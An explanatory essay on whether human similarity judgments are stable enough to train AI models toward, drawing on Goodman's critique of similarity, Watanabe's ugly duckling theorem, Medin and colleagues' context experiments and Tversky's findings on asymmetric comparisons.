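# Can human similarity judgments be a fixed target for aligning AI models?

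## What it means to align a model to human similarity judgments

Representational alignment is how similarly two information-processing systems, such as two people, a person and a monkey, or a person and an AI model, represent the same things. In their survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) use the term to bring together work in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning that had gone by half a dozen names.

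Researchers often compare an AI model with a person by comparing how similar things are for each. A person can rate how alike a horse and a cow are. A model represents each animal as a list of numbers, and researchers can measure how close the two lists are. Some researchers measure how well the two kinds of similarity agree. Others also adjust the model until things that people judge similar have lists that are close together. Human similarity judgments then serve as a training target, which raises the question of whether they are stable enough for that purpose.

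### Embeddings and the similarity read from them

An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an item, treated as a point in a space. When a neural network processes an image, each unit has some level of activation, and researchers usually use the activations of a late layer as the embedding. *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2018) compared four image classifiers with people, using embeddings of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers per image.

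A simple model might describe each thing with two numbers, the first for how animal-like it is and the second for how much people ride it. The horse could then be at (4, 3), the cow at (4, 0) and the bicycle at (0, 3). The dimensions of a real model seldom have such clear meanings. The similarity between two points can be measured in several ways. One is the straight-line distance between them, where a smaller distance means higher similarity. Another is the inner product, which multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of the two arrows from the origin to the points, so it depends only on the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

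| Pair | Distance | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse and cow | 3 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Horse and bicycle | 4 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Cow and bicycle | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Here the measures give the same order, but they don't always. A second cow at (8, 0) would have a cosine of 1 with the first but lie 4 units away from it, farther than the horse is. The choice may matter little in practice, since Peterson and colleagues used inner products and got essentially the same results with distances.

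Whichever measure is used, the result depends only on the two points. The horse is exactly as similar to the bicycle as the bicycle is to the horse, and adding a tractor to the scene changes neither result. People's similarity judgments may or may not have these properties.

### How researchers collect the judgments

The simplest method is to ask people for ratings. Peterson and colleagues gathered 120 photographs in each of six groups, such as animals, fruits and furniture, and asked online workers to rate pairs from the same group on a scale from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). They paid two cents for every four pairs rated. Each group had 7,140 pairs, and each pair received ten ratings, so all six groups took 428,400 ratings from more than 1,200 people. The researchers then averaged the ten ratings of each pair to produce one table of similarities per group. The number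 of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of images, so a group of a thousand images would have 499,500 pairs.

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two, so they don't have to interpret a rating scale. If someone shown the horse, the cow and the bicycle picks the bicycle, the choice implies that horse and cow are the most similar pair. The THINGS judgments, a large collection on everyday objects, are of this kind. To turn choices into an embedding, researchers place the items at random and then move them until people's choices become probable. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the survey, gives the probability that people treat a pair as the most similar of the three as *e* raised to that pair's inner product, divided by the sum of the same quantity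 over all three pairs. For the points above, this is e¹⁶ / (e¹⁶ + e⁹ + e⁰), or about 99.9 percent for horse and cow. Halving every coordinate leaves the angles the same but lowers the probability to about 84 percent. The lengths of the arrows therefore carry information about how divided people are, and cosine similarity discards it.

Other tasks vary the number of items in view. In one, people see a query image beside a set of candidates and choose the one or two most like it. In another, they arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together, and the experimenter uses the distances to measure dissimilarity. A single arrangement of twenty pictures yields 190 distances, but a flat screen limits the arrangement to two dimensions. *Aligned Machine* (2026), a benchmark for models that embed both pictures and text, uses judgments of which of two pairs is more alike.

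These methods may not all measure the same quantity, because they show people different things. Someone who rates how similar a horse and a cow are sees only that pair, or at most a few other pairs on the page, while someone who arranges twenty pictures also sees the other eighteen. Whether the other pictures change the judgment is an empirical question.

### Comparing a model with people

The 4,096 numbers in a model's embedding do not correspond one by one to anything in a person, so researchers compare relations among items instead. The standard technique is representational similarity analysis. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), for instance, computes a table of dissimilarities between every two images for each system, then takes the rank correlation between the tables. If people rate the similarity of horse and cow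 at 7, horse and bicycle at 4, and cow and bicycle at 1, the toy model above agrees with them perfectly, because it puts the three pairs in the same order.

Before any adjustment, the best classifier that Peterson and colleagues tested explained 58 percent of the variance in people's similarity ratings for animals and only 19 percent for furniture. They then modeled the similarity of two images as a weighted sum of the products of their embedding coordinates, with one weight per dimension fitted to the human ratings. This raised the figures to 84 and 67 percent, though a control form of cross-validation gave 74 and 35 percent. For furniture, 35 percent is probably the safer figure to quote, because 67 percent is slightly above the reliability of the human ratings (0.65). The networks are old, but researchers still use the method of leaving a model unchanged and learning a transformation of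 its embeddings.

### Why anyone wants this

Psychologists want models that predict human judgments. If a model can roughly predict how similar people would find new photographs, psychologists can use it to test theories on thousands of images that no participant has rated. They are also interested in its errors, because a model that makes mistakes where people do not is probably relying on different features from the ones people use.

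Engineers have a more practical motive: they want models to learn from few examples. If a model already groups things as people do, a handful of labelled pictures may be enough to teach it a new category that people use. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, modelled this as a communication game. Alice sees a new object and Bob does not. She tells him where it belongs by answering questions of the form "is it closer to *b* than to *c*?", and Bob interprets the answers in his own space. If the two always agree about such triplets, each answer gives Bob one bit of information. If they disagree on one triplet in ten, an answer gives him about half a bit, and he needs nearly twice as many. If they disagree on half, he learns nothing. If they disagree on more than half and Bob knows it, he learns more again because he can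 reverse Alice's answers. The paper therefore predicted a U-shaped curve, with the worst learning at middling alignment.

Among 491 vision models scored for alignment with the human similarity ratings from the 2018 study, the most and least aligned both learned new categories from few examples better than those in between. Robustness followed a similar pattern. On a set of natural photographs that fool most classifiers, the five most aligned models (by one of three measures) classified 60 percent correctly, the five least aligned 31 percent, and five from the middle 10 percent.

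The right-hand arm of the U, where few-shot learning improves as alignment rises, is the part that matters for training. The evidence for it looks fairly strong, although alignment predicted only about 20 percent of the variance in learning from a single example, and the relation weakened on images unlike those that people had rated. The left-hand arm is harder to interpret. All the models in the BEiT family combined very low alignment with good few-shot learning, so the pattern may come from particular model designs rather than from reversed answers. Comparing existing models also cannot show that alignment causes the benefit. Experiments that change a given model's alignment are better evidence. Sucholutsky and colleagues report one in which fitting vision models to odd-one-out choices improved both few-shot learning and the detection of anomalous images. AligNet, a 2025 method for training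 vision models on a human similarity structure, has a similar aim.

Human similarity judgments are not the right target for every task. Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that a model for protein folding or drug design should match the laws that govern the system, not human impressions of the molecules.

### Shared representations and shared values

In AI safety, "alignment" usually refers to a model's goals or values, such as whether it tries to do what people want or what would be good for them. Representational alignment is a different property. A shopkeeper and a shoplifter, for example, sort the goods on a shelf in much the same way even though they have different goals.

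In Sucholutsky and Griffiths's view, a shared way of representing the world is a precursor to expressing shared values, so the two may still be linked. They imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist meeting a modern chemist. Both know the same materials well, but they categorize them so differently that they would have trouble explaining to each other what they value or what an experiment shows.

Sucholutsky and colleagues make a more guarded claim in the survey. They cite work that found directions inside language models related to honesty and steered the models along them. They take this as a hint that human-like representations could help with value alignment, "at the very least as pre-conditioning for more targeted interventions". They also grant that aligned representations are neither necessary for aligned outputs nor enough to guarantee them. Two systems can behave identically with quite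 different internal representations, just as two different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list. They still argue for a connection because representations constrain what a system will readily learn to do. That is a reason to study the connection, but it falls far short of evidence that a model with human-like similarities will have good intentions.

### What could be fixed about the target

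Training needs something to aim at, and "fixed" can mean at least three different things here.

On the most demanding reading, each pair of items has one fixed similarity value, and every well-run task is an attempt to measure it. This target is context-free, meaning that the value is the same whatever the circumstances. The averaged tables of Peterson and colleagues have this form, and so do the similarities from any model that embeds each image on its own. People's answers can still vary around a fixed value. If ratings of horse and cow scatter around 7 for no identifiable reason, averaging deals with the scatter. But if they settle around 7 in one setting and around 3 in another, the average depends on how often the experimenter sampled each setting. Similarly, Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that the average over a large group of people may not represent any individual in it. The philosopher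 Nelson Goodman objected to the whole idea, arguing that "similar" means nothing until someone names a respect, the property on which the two things are to be compared.

A fixed rule is a weaker requirement. It lets the similarity of a pair vary with context, as long as the same context always gives the same value. Context here means everything besides the two items that affects a judgment, including the other items in view, the instructions and their wording, and the judge's goal and knowledge. A target of this kind, which assigns a number to a pair in a given context, is a context-conditioned target. In the toy example, suppose someone needs to get to the next village and cares mostly about what can be ridden. If the weight of the animal dimension is cut to a quarter, the inner product of horse and cow drops from 16 to 4, while that of horse and bicycle stays at 9. The bicycle is now the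 closer match, although no point has moved. According to *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026), the psychologist Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that a geometric model can fit human judgments very well once its dimensions have weights specific to the context. In such a model, the points and whatever determines the weights stay fixed. Someone has to specify how the weights are determined, and the method has to work for contexts that no experimenter has tried, because otherwise the rule is just a longer list of values.

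The remaining possibility is that the process is fixed, so that people compare things in the same way everywhere, even if nobody could tabulate the results. One candidate, which *Aligned Machine* cites from cognitive research, is structural alignment (another sense of the word), in which people match the relations within two things and give those matches priority over surface features. A heart and a water pump look nothing alike, but each pushes a liquid around a circuit. A cardiologist and a child could both compare them in this way and still give different answers, because they know different things about hearts. A model aligned in this sense would have to compare things as people do, and matching their ratings would not prove that it did.

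Evidence can rule out one reading of "fixed" without ruling out another. If a rating changes when the experimenter rewords the question, it has no fixed value, but it may well follow a fixed rule, provided it changes in a regular way. A fixed process would yield a usable rule only if researchers could write down everything that goes into it, including the many things a judge knows. The remaining questions are whether the evidence on human judgment supports a fixed value, a fixed rule or only a fixed process, and whether researchers could train a model toward it.

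## Goodman's objection that similarity needs a respect

Goodman thought that other philosophers relied on similarity to explain far too much. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, an essay from his 1972 collection *Problems and Projects*, he called it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". Most of the strictures concern particular uses of similarity in philosophy, such as explaining what makes a drawing a picture of something. In the seventh, which is general, Goodman argued that similarity is not the same as having properties in common and cannot be measured by counting them. If he was right, someone who rates the similarity of horse and cow as 7 is not estimating a value that the pair already had, and there is no context-free value to align a model to.

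### Four attempts at a definition

Goodman reached this conclusion by trying the natural definitions in turn. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, then everything is similar to everything, because any two things share some property. A horse and a bicycle, for example, are both heavier than a teaspoon. If two things must share every property to be similar, then nothing is similar to anything else, because two different things always differ in some property.

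Goodman argued that "more similar" cannot be defined as "having more properties in common", because a horse has exactly as many properties in common with a bicycle as with a cow. He treated a property as the class of things that have it, so that redness is the class of red things, and he counted every class. In a world of three things, any two of them are both members of exactly two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. A larger world has more classes, but the number that two things have in common is still the same for every pair.

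The remaining option is to weight properties by importance, so that a horse and a cow count as more alike because the properties they share matter more. Goodman accepted that this gives an answer, but objected that importance changes with the context and the interests of whoever is comparing. At an airport check-in desk, an onlooker may notice the shape and color of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about their destination and owner. Similarly, three glasses might hold water, hydrochloric acid, and water with red vegetable dye. The first two look more alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third because both are safe to drink.

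Goodman compared similarity with motion. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the ground, so "she is moving" is incomplete without a frame of reference. "These two are similar" is also incomplete until the speaker says in what respect, but Goodman thought similarity had a further problem, because stating the respect makes the word unnecessary. "These two are similar in that both are red" means "these two are both red". He concluded that "is similar to" works like a blank that the speaker has to fill in each time. He granted that ordinary conversation often fills it without anyone noticing, and that similarity is then definite. He objected to expecting the word to keep a meaning outside its context.

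Another of his examples applies to pairwise similarity ratings. In one set of three discs, one is half red and half blue, one is half blue and half yellow, and one is half yellow and half red. Any two share a color, but no color appears on all three. In a second set, each disc is half red, with a different color on the other half. The two sets could have identical tables of pairwise similarities, so someone who had only the table could not tell whether all the members of a cluster shared a feature.

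### The ugly duckling

Satosi Watanabe proved a more careful version of the counting argument. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it seems to make an ugly duckling and a swan as similar as two swans. Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets out the proof, which concerns predicates. A predicate is what remains of a sentence when a name is removed, so removing "snow" from "snow is white" leaves "is white". Predicates that necessarily apply to the same things count as one, so if two triangles are already counted as sharing "is a triangle", sharing "is three-sided" adds nothing. If some predicates are available, so is any predicate built from them with "and", "or" and "not".

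Suppose that the predicates can tell *n* things apart. Each predicate then amounts to a list of the things it applies to. Each thing is either on the list or off it, so there are 2ⁿ possible lists. Two things share a predicate when both are on its list. Each of the other *n* − 2 things can still be on or off, so any two things share the same number of predicates, 2ⁿ⁻².

With a horse, a cow, a bicycle and a tractor, there are 16 predicates, one for each possible group of them, including the empty group. The horse and the cow share four: the predicate that applies to just those two, the one that adds the bicycle, the one that adds the tractor, and the one that applies to everything. Every other pair, such as the horse and the bicycle, also shares four. For each pair, four more predicates apply only to the first thing, four only to the second, and four to neither. Goodman's total is 15 because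 he left out the predicate that applies to nothing. If the degree of similarity is the number of predicates true of both things divided by the number true of at least one, every pair scores 4 out of 12.

An embedding built from these predicates has the same defect. Each of the four things gets sixteen coordinates, one per predicate, with a 1 where the predicate applies and a 0 where it does not. Every pair then has an inner product of 4 and a cosine of 0.5. Some pairs become more alike than others only if the predicates have unequal weights. In the third and last columns of the table, only three predicates have any weight: "is an animal" (horse and cow), "has wheels" (bicycle and tractor) and "people ride it" (all but the cow). They weigh 5, 4 and 2 in the third column, and 1, 1 and 8 in the last, as they might for someone who needs to get to the next village. Each entry in these columns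 is the total weight of the predicates that the pair shares.

| Pair | All 16 predicates weighted equally | Weighted by kind of thing | Weighted by riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse and cow | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Horse and bicycle | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Horse and tractor | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Cow and bicycle | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow and tractor | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle and tractor | 4 | 6 | 9 |

Other weights could have produced any other pattern. Six of the sixteen predicates apply to exactly two things, one predicate for each pair, so weighting only those six can give each pair any number. Any limit on the table therefore has to come from whatever sets the weights, since the logic alone imposes none.

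Peterson and colleagues derived the weights from people's ratings of photographs. Their networks had far fewer dimensions than there are possible predicates, so much of the selection had already happened in training. They then used the ratings to adjust the remaining dimensions to whatever respects the raters had in mind.

### Could one count only the real properties?

Most of the sixteen predicates seem contrived. Nobody would mention "is a cow or a bicycle" when comparing a cow with a bicycle. Counting only simple predicates such as "has wheels" would exclude them, but which predicates are simple depends on the language. Goodman had made this point earlier with the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. English speakers find "grue" contrived because they have to define it using "green" and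 "blue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and a matching word for the opposite case would have to define "green" using those words, and would find it just as contrived. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treated the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as two cases of one kind of relativity and proved a theorem that covers both.

Metaphysicians have proposed principled restrictions on properties that do not depend on anyone's vocabulary. Blumson examines several and finds that they fail. David Armstrong, for instance, held that there are no negative properties and no "or" properties, but that if something has two properties, it also has the property of having both. Suppose a tile has the properties of being red and being square. Then being red and square is also a property. But "is red" applies to exactly the same things as "is red, or is red and square", so being red is an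 "or" property, which Armstrong forbids, unless being red is the same property as being red and square. The same argument applies to being square, so being red and being square would be one property. By this reasoning, no object can have more than one property. Two objects that differ at all then share none, and their similarity is zero instead of the earlier one third.

Blumson thinks that weighting predicates works better than restricting them, though he does not claim to have ruled out every restriction. His reason is that any restriction is itself a crude weighting, with 1 for the predicates it admits and 0 for the rest. Logic constrains the weights a little. Being red and square should count for at least as much as being red, and being red or square should count for at most as much as being red. A further rule, borrowed from probability theory, is too strict because it can force "red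 or orange" to weigh the same as "yellow or purple", although red and orange things look more alike. Blumson therefore relaxes it, and logic still permits a great many weightings.

He also leaves open what the weights are. For Goodman they were degrees of importance to somebody. David Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and on that view each pair might have one true similarity. That similarity would be an odd target for training on human judgments. Lewis's best examples of natural properties are physical ones such as mass and charge, and Blumson points out that everyday objects don't typically resemble each other in those respects. If a more suitable set of natural properties existed, people's ratings would be evidence about it only to the extent that people weighted properties by how natural they are. A model trained on the ratings would learn people's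 weights whether or not they matched the natural ones.

### Similarity as a result of concepts

If the weights come from people, one possible source is the concepts people already have. This reverses a common explanation of concepts, in which people group horses with cows because the two are similar. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that the real explanation is whatever selects the attributes that count, and that similarity is "at least as much a consequence as a cause of conceptual coherence". They also concluded that there is no unique answer to how similar two objects are.

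*Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) reviews evidence that fits this view. Physics novices tend to sort problems by surface features, while experts sort them by underlying principles. In an experiment by Lance Rips, people imagined an object three inches across and compared it with a quarter and a pizza. They judged it more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because they knew that pizzas vary in size and quarters do not.

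A model trained on similarity judgments would then be learning something that people's concepts produce. The judgments would still be useful, since the way an expert sorts problems reveals a good deal about what the expert knows. But novices and experts would train a model toward different concepts, and their ratings alone would not be enough to decide whose to prefer.

Defenders of similarity can reply that it works well in practice. People agree fairly well when they rate the same pairs, and researchers can turn the ratings into stable maps and use them to predict how people categorize things. Medin and colleagues anticipate that critics will answer that experimenters and participants may share an unspoken sense of which features matter, and that experimenters tend to choose settings in which those features stay constant. Agreement under such conditions could show that everyone assumed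 the same respect. Similarly, when researchers report reliability figures for the judgments they use in training, two halves of a group can agree closely because everyone saw the same photographs under the same instructions.

### How comparing two things can select the respects

Medin and colleagues accept that similarity needs respects but deny that someone has to supply them from outside. Goodman claimed that naming the respect makes the word "similar" unnecessary. They reply that this is true if the respect is a single property, but people usually combine many properties into one judgment, and a list of the properties does not specify how they combine them. Models of categorization, for example, multiply matches and mismatches instead of adding them, which makes similarity fall off exponentially with distance. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that this exponential curve is a universal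 law of generalization.

Leaving the respects unstated can also be useful. Someone who has never heard of a quagga and learns that quaggas are similar to zebras might guess fairly confidently that they have hooves, and less confidently that they have stripes. On Goodman's account, the remark should convey nothing until the speaker says in what respect the animals are similar. Medin and colleagues admit that they have only their intuitions about the quagga, but it seems right that people say "similar" partly because they expect to find further resemblances that they cannot yet list.

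The more original part of Medin and colleagues' reply is that comparing two things helps determine which of their features count. Goodman's critique had made similarity look like a chameleon. They suggest "two yoked chameleons" instead, each adjusting to the other, so the pair is more orderly than either would be alone.

To test this, they showed 24 students at the University of Michigan pairs of simple drawings and asked them to type in what the two had in common and how they differed. The drawings came in 21 sets of three, and in 17 of the sets drawing B was ambiguous. In one set, B could be seen as having three or four prongs, depending on whether the viewer took the rightmost bump for part of the base or for a prong. Drawing A clearly had three, and drawing C clearly had four. Each student saw B with only one of the other two.

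The number of prongs people saw in B depended heavily on its companion, which would not happen if they read off B's features before comparing it with anything. On average, students interpreted B to match its companion in 15.75 descriptions per set and the other way in 4.86. The bias also appeared when they listed differences, by 7.20 to 4.76. Students who saw B beside the four-pronged drawing often wrote that B's last prong was warped, which assumes that B has four prongs.

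In the other four sets, B was unambiguous and the pattern reversed. On average, 6.25 descriptions mentioned the critical features that B shared with its companion, and 19.25 mentioned the critical features that differed. Students apparently interpreted B to match its companion when the drawing allowed it, and otherwise mentioned the differences. Four sets is a small sample, and because the students gave no ratings, the experiment shows which features they compared but not how similar they found the drawings. Medin and colleagues also concede that the experiment cannot separate an effect of comparison from a more general effect of context.

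Other experiments they describe suggest that people match the parts of two things before deciding how much each match counts. Arthur Markman and Dedre Gentner used two scenes. In the first, a woman was receiving something, and in the second, a woman was giving something to a squirrel. People were asked what in the second scene went with the woman in the first. Those who had just rated the similarity of the scenes were far more likely than others to choose the squirrel, which had the same role, apparently because rating the scenes had led them to line up the roles.

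A 1991 experiment by Goldstone, Medin and Gentner conflicts with the weighted sum in the table above. Participants chose which of two groups of geometric figures was more like a standard group. Some groups matched the standard in attributes, such as containing a triangle, and others in relations, such as having two figures of the same shape. An extra attribute match counted for more when the groups already matched the standard mostly in attributes, and an extra relational match counted for more when they already matched it mostly in relations. The researchers acknowledge that participants may just have been guessing which sort of match the experimenter had in mind. Whatever the reason for the choices, no fixed weight per feature would reproduce them, because in a weighted sum a shared triangle adds the same amount regardless of what else the two groups share.

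### Sunrise, sunset and sunbeam

None of this shows that the rating of a pair changes. Medin and colleagues tested whether it does by asking 63 students to rate the similarity of words on a scale from 1 to 9. The words came in sets of three. In eight sets, the second word was the opposite of the first and the third was related to the first in some other way, as with sunrise, sunset and sunbeam. Students rated some pairs in isolation. For other sets, they saw all three words at once, in a triangle, and rated how similar the top word was to each of the other two.

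| Pair | Rated on its own | Rated with all three words in view |
|---|---|---|
| Sunrise and sunset | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Sunrise and sunbeam | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Black and white | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Black and red | 4.2 | 4.9 |

People rated sunrise as more similar to sunbeam than to sunset when they saw each pair separately, but the order reversed when they saw all three words together. Across the eight sets of words, seeing all three raised the average rating for opposites from 4.5 to 5.5, and for the other pairs only from 5.0 to 5.3. Medin and colleagues attribute the reversal to a change in the respects in which people compare the words. They argue that people who see only a pair of opposites notice the one dimension on which the words differ, while a third word draws attention to what the opposites share. Adding red to black and white, for example, makes it noticeable that black and white both lack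 a hue.

Students rated the opposites as less similar than the other pairs when they saw each pair separately, but as slightly more similar when they saw both together. If they had just been spreading their answers over the scale, seeing both pairs together should have pushed the opposites toward the bottom and widened the gap, so they were probably doing more than that.

Another 30 sets contained a metaphor, such as skin, bark and hair, where bark is to a tree as skin is to a body. When students saw all three words together, the average rating for the ordinary pairs rose from 5.0 to 5.8, while the rating for the metaphorical pairs hardly changed. Students rated skin as more similar to bark than to hair when they judged the pairs separately (6.6 against 4.7), but as slightly more similar to hair when they saw all three words. Medin and colleagues admit they did not predict this exact pattern,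 which makes their account of it less convincing than their account of the opposites.

Full reversals were rare, occurring in two of the eight sets with opposites and two of the 30 with metaphors. A model trained on ratings from either setting would usually rank the two pairs as people did in the other setting, but it would get the sizes of the differences wrong.

### A value for each pair, or only a process

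The experiment with the drawings is compatible with one fixed similarity value per pair, even if people see three prongs in B when comparing it with A and four when comparing it with C. But the result casts doubt on the idea that B is represented by the same set of features, or the same point in a space, in both comparisons. An embedding with enough dimensions can still fit any symmetric table of ratings, much as the six two-member predicates did above. But if it needs a separate dimension for every pair, it only reproduces the table and can't predict the similarity of a pair that nobody rated.

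No single similarity rating for sunrise and sunset is right both when the pair stands alone and when sunbeam is in view. Averaging the ratings from the two settings puts sunrise's similarity to sunset at 5.5 and to sunbeam at 5.45, practically a tie, although the ratings were not close to a tie in either setting. The average makes little sense as a measurement of one underlying quantity. It may still be a tolerable approximation for the many pairs whose order does not change. Goldstone (1995), in *Mainstream and avant-garde similarity*, reviews evidence for fairly constrained, invariant judgments alongside the flexible ones. He relates both kinds to the purpose of similarity judgments, which is to make inferences from one thing to another, and argues that some situations call for the flexible kind.

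Even a good table of pairwise similarities would not always let a model learn categories from a few examples, which is what engineers want it for. Medin and colleagues report that one group of people judged Doberman pinschers to be more like raccoons than like sharks. Another group was asked whether Dobermans belonged with boars, lions and sharks or with boars, lions and raccoons, and chose the set with sharks. Boars and lions appear in both sets, so any method that adds up the similarities from the first experiment would put Dobermans in the set with raccoons. The likely explanation is that boars, lions and sharks together suggest ferocity, a respect that was less prominent when people compared Dobermans with sharks alone.

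One could keep a single value per pair by choosing a standard setting and ignoring the others. Goodman considered something close to this when he discussed the maps of colors and tones that psychologists make from people's comparisons in the laboratory. He allowed that such a map could provide a standard measure of similarity, but doubted that anyone could check it against everyday judgments, which have no standard conditions. He concluded that the laboratory results create a measure more than they reflect one. On this view, an engineer who trains a model on averaged ratings is adopting a convention, which is fine as long as nobody describes the result as how similar people find things in general.

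Medin and colleagues argue that similarity judgments vary a great deal but change systematically with the setting. They cite the effects of which item is compared to which, what other options are available, and the purpose of the comparison. A snake and a raccoon, for example, seem more alike when considered as pets. If all such changes are systematic, a target that depends on context is possible in principle. Goodman's argument does not rule this out, because he agreed that similarity is definite once the context is fixed.

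The 1993 paper does not turn this process into a rule. Medin and colleagues offer a framework and point to two computer models of how people match the parts of two things, but neither model has a well-specified way of deciding what the features are, and it was the features that changed when students looked at the ambiguous drawings. They also warn that "context" can become so broad that it predicts nothing because it can explain any result. And they grant the critics that goals, theories and beliefs explain the judgment to the extent that they fix similarity. A rule for training would need to take them as inputs.

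## Tversky's countries: direction and wording change the answer

Medin and colleagues listed the direction of a comparison among the things that change its result. Much of the evidence comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who asked Israeli students in the 1970s to compare countries. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued against treating similarity as a kind of distance, as most psychologists then did and most AI models still do. If North Korea is more similar to China than China is to North Korea, a model that gives each pair one number must get at least one of the two comparisons wrong.

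### The axioms of distance

A distance, or metric, has to satisfy three axioms. If δ(a,b) is the distance from a to b, they are:

- Minimality: δ(a,b) ≥ δ(a,a) = 0. Everything is at distance zero from itself, and nothing else is closer.
- Symmetry: δ(a,b) = δ(b,a). The distance is the same in both directions.
- The triangle inequality: δ(a,b) + δ(b,c) ≥ δ(a,c). Going through b is never shorter than going straight from a to c.

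Minimality implies that everything is equally similar to itself, but when people judge whether two identical items are the same, they are right more often for some items than for others. In some recognition experiments, people even mistake an item for another more often than they recognize it. Inner products, one measure used on embeddings, avoid this problem because they need not satisfy minimality. In the earlier toy model, the cow at (4, 0) has an inner product of 16 with itself and 32 with the second cow at (8, 0).

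Tversky adapted an example from William James to argue against the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were hardly similar. Goodman would presumably have said that the basis of comparison changed from geography to politics. Ratings alone cannot refute the triangle inequality, because a rating scale has no natural zero. Suppose the three dissimilarities are 2, 3 and 9. The route through Cuba is 5, shorter than the direct route of 9, which violates the inequality. But adding 4 to each dissimilarity gives 6, 7 and 13, which satisfies it.

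Tversky called minimality "somewhat problematic", the triangle inequality "hardly compelling" and symmetry "apparently false". Symmetry matters most of the three for AI models because straight-line distance, inner product and cosine are all symmetric.

### The contrast model

Tversky proposed that people compare features instead of positions in a space. Let A be the set of features of a, and B the set of features of b. The features they share are A∩B, those that only a has are A−B, and those that only b has are B−A. Similarity should rise with the shared features and fall with the others. A block letter E, for example, should be more similar to F than to I, because it has more strokes in common with F. From this and some further assumptions about how people order pairs by similarity, he derived the contrast model:

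S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

Here f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are nonnegative weights. If θ is 1 and α and β are 0, only shared features count, as in the earlier table of weighted predicates. If θ is 0 and α and β are 1, only unshared features count, and dissimilarity behaves like a distance. The model therefore covers a family of similarity measures, and the task determines the weights.

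It does not resolve Goodman's objection, though. Tversky assumed that people first extract a short list of relevant features from everything they know about the two things, and the formula applies only to that list. The salience of a feature can also change with the other items in view.

To find out when direction matters, one can subtract the similarity of b to a from that of a to b. The shared features cancel:

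S(a,b) − S(b,a) = −αf(A−B) − βf(B−A) + αf(B−A) + βf(A−B) = (α − β)[f(B−A) − f(A−B)]

The result is zero if α equals β, or if the features only a has are as salient as those only b has. Tversky expected α and β to be equal when someone asks how similar a and b are to each other. When someone asks how similar a is to b, he expected people to focus on a, the subject of the sentence, and give its features more weight. This makes α larger than β, so the less salient thing is more similar to the more salient one than the other way round.

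Tversky and Gati (1978), in *Studies of Similarity*, use the example of a toy train and a real one. Most features of the toy are also features of the real train, but a real train has many that the toy lacks. Suppose that the shared features have a salience of 5, those of the toy alone 1, and those of the real train alone 4. With θ = 1, α = 0.7 and β = 0.3:

- The similarity of the toy train to the real train is 5 − 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.1.
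- The similarity of the real train to the toy train is 5 − 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.9.

The difference is 1.2, which matches the formula: (0.7 − 0.3) × (4 − 1).

A symmetric model has to give both comparisons the same number. If the training data contain equally many ratings in each direction, the number with the smallest squared error is the mean, 2.5, which is 0.6 too low in one direction and 0.6 too high in the other. If three quarters of the ratings compare the toy to the real train, the best number rises to 2.8, even though people's judgments haven't changed.

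The mean could still be the right answer if the question is how similar the two trains are to each other. With α and β both at 0.5, the contrast model gives 5 − 0.5 − 2 = 2.5. This assumes that the weights average out when the question has no direction, which would need testing.

### What Tversky found

The students compared 21 pairs of countries, each pairing a more prominent country with a less prominent one, such as the USA and Mexico. Tversky first asked 69 of them which country they preferred to name first in each comparison. For every pair, most chose the less prominent country. For example, 66 students chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three chose the reverse.

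That could just be a habit of speech, so Tversky also collected similarity ratings. Two groups of 77 students rated the same 21 pairs of countries on a scale from 1 to 20, with the order of the countries reversed between the groups. On average, students rated less prominent countries as more similar to prominent ones than the reverse, and the difference was statistically significant (t(20) = 2.92, p < .01).

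The difference between directions was also small. Tversky and Gati report an average of 0.42 points on the 20-point scale, while ratings of the pairs ranged from about 3 (the USSR and Israel) to about 17 (the USA and Canada). Mexico's similarity to the USA was rated roughly a point higher than the reverse, and so was North Korea's to China. In at least four pairs, including Japan and the Philippines, the difference was in the opposite direction. A symmetric table would lose little of the information in these ratings, although it might put pairs with similar ratings in the wrong order.

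The effect was larger in an experiment with block letters. In each trial, a participant saw two letters one after the other, each for about a thousandth of a second on a noisy screen, and said whether they were the same. The 32 participants knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. Tversky looked at pairs in which one letter contains the other, as E contains F. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1 percent of the time when the standard was the fuller letter and 12.4 percent when it was the simpler one, so they mistook the simpler letter for the fuller one more often than the reverse.

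Researchers had usually attributed such asymmetries to response bias, since people who have to name a letter may say some names more readily than others. Nobody had to name anything here, which rules out that explanation. But people might still have been readier to answer "same" when the standard was a fuller letter, perhaps because fuller letters are harder to see clearly.

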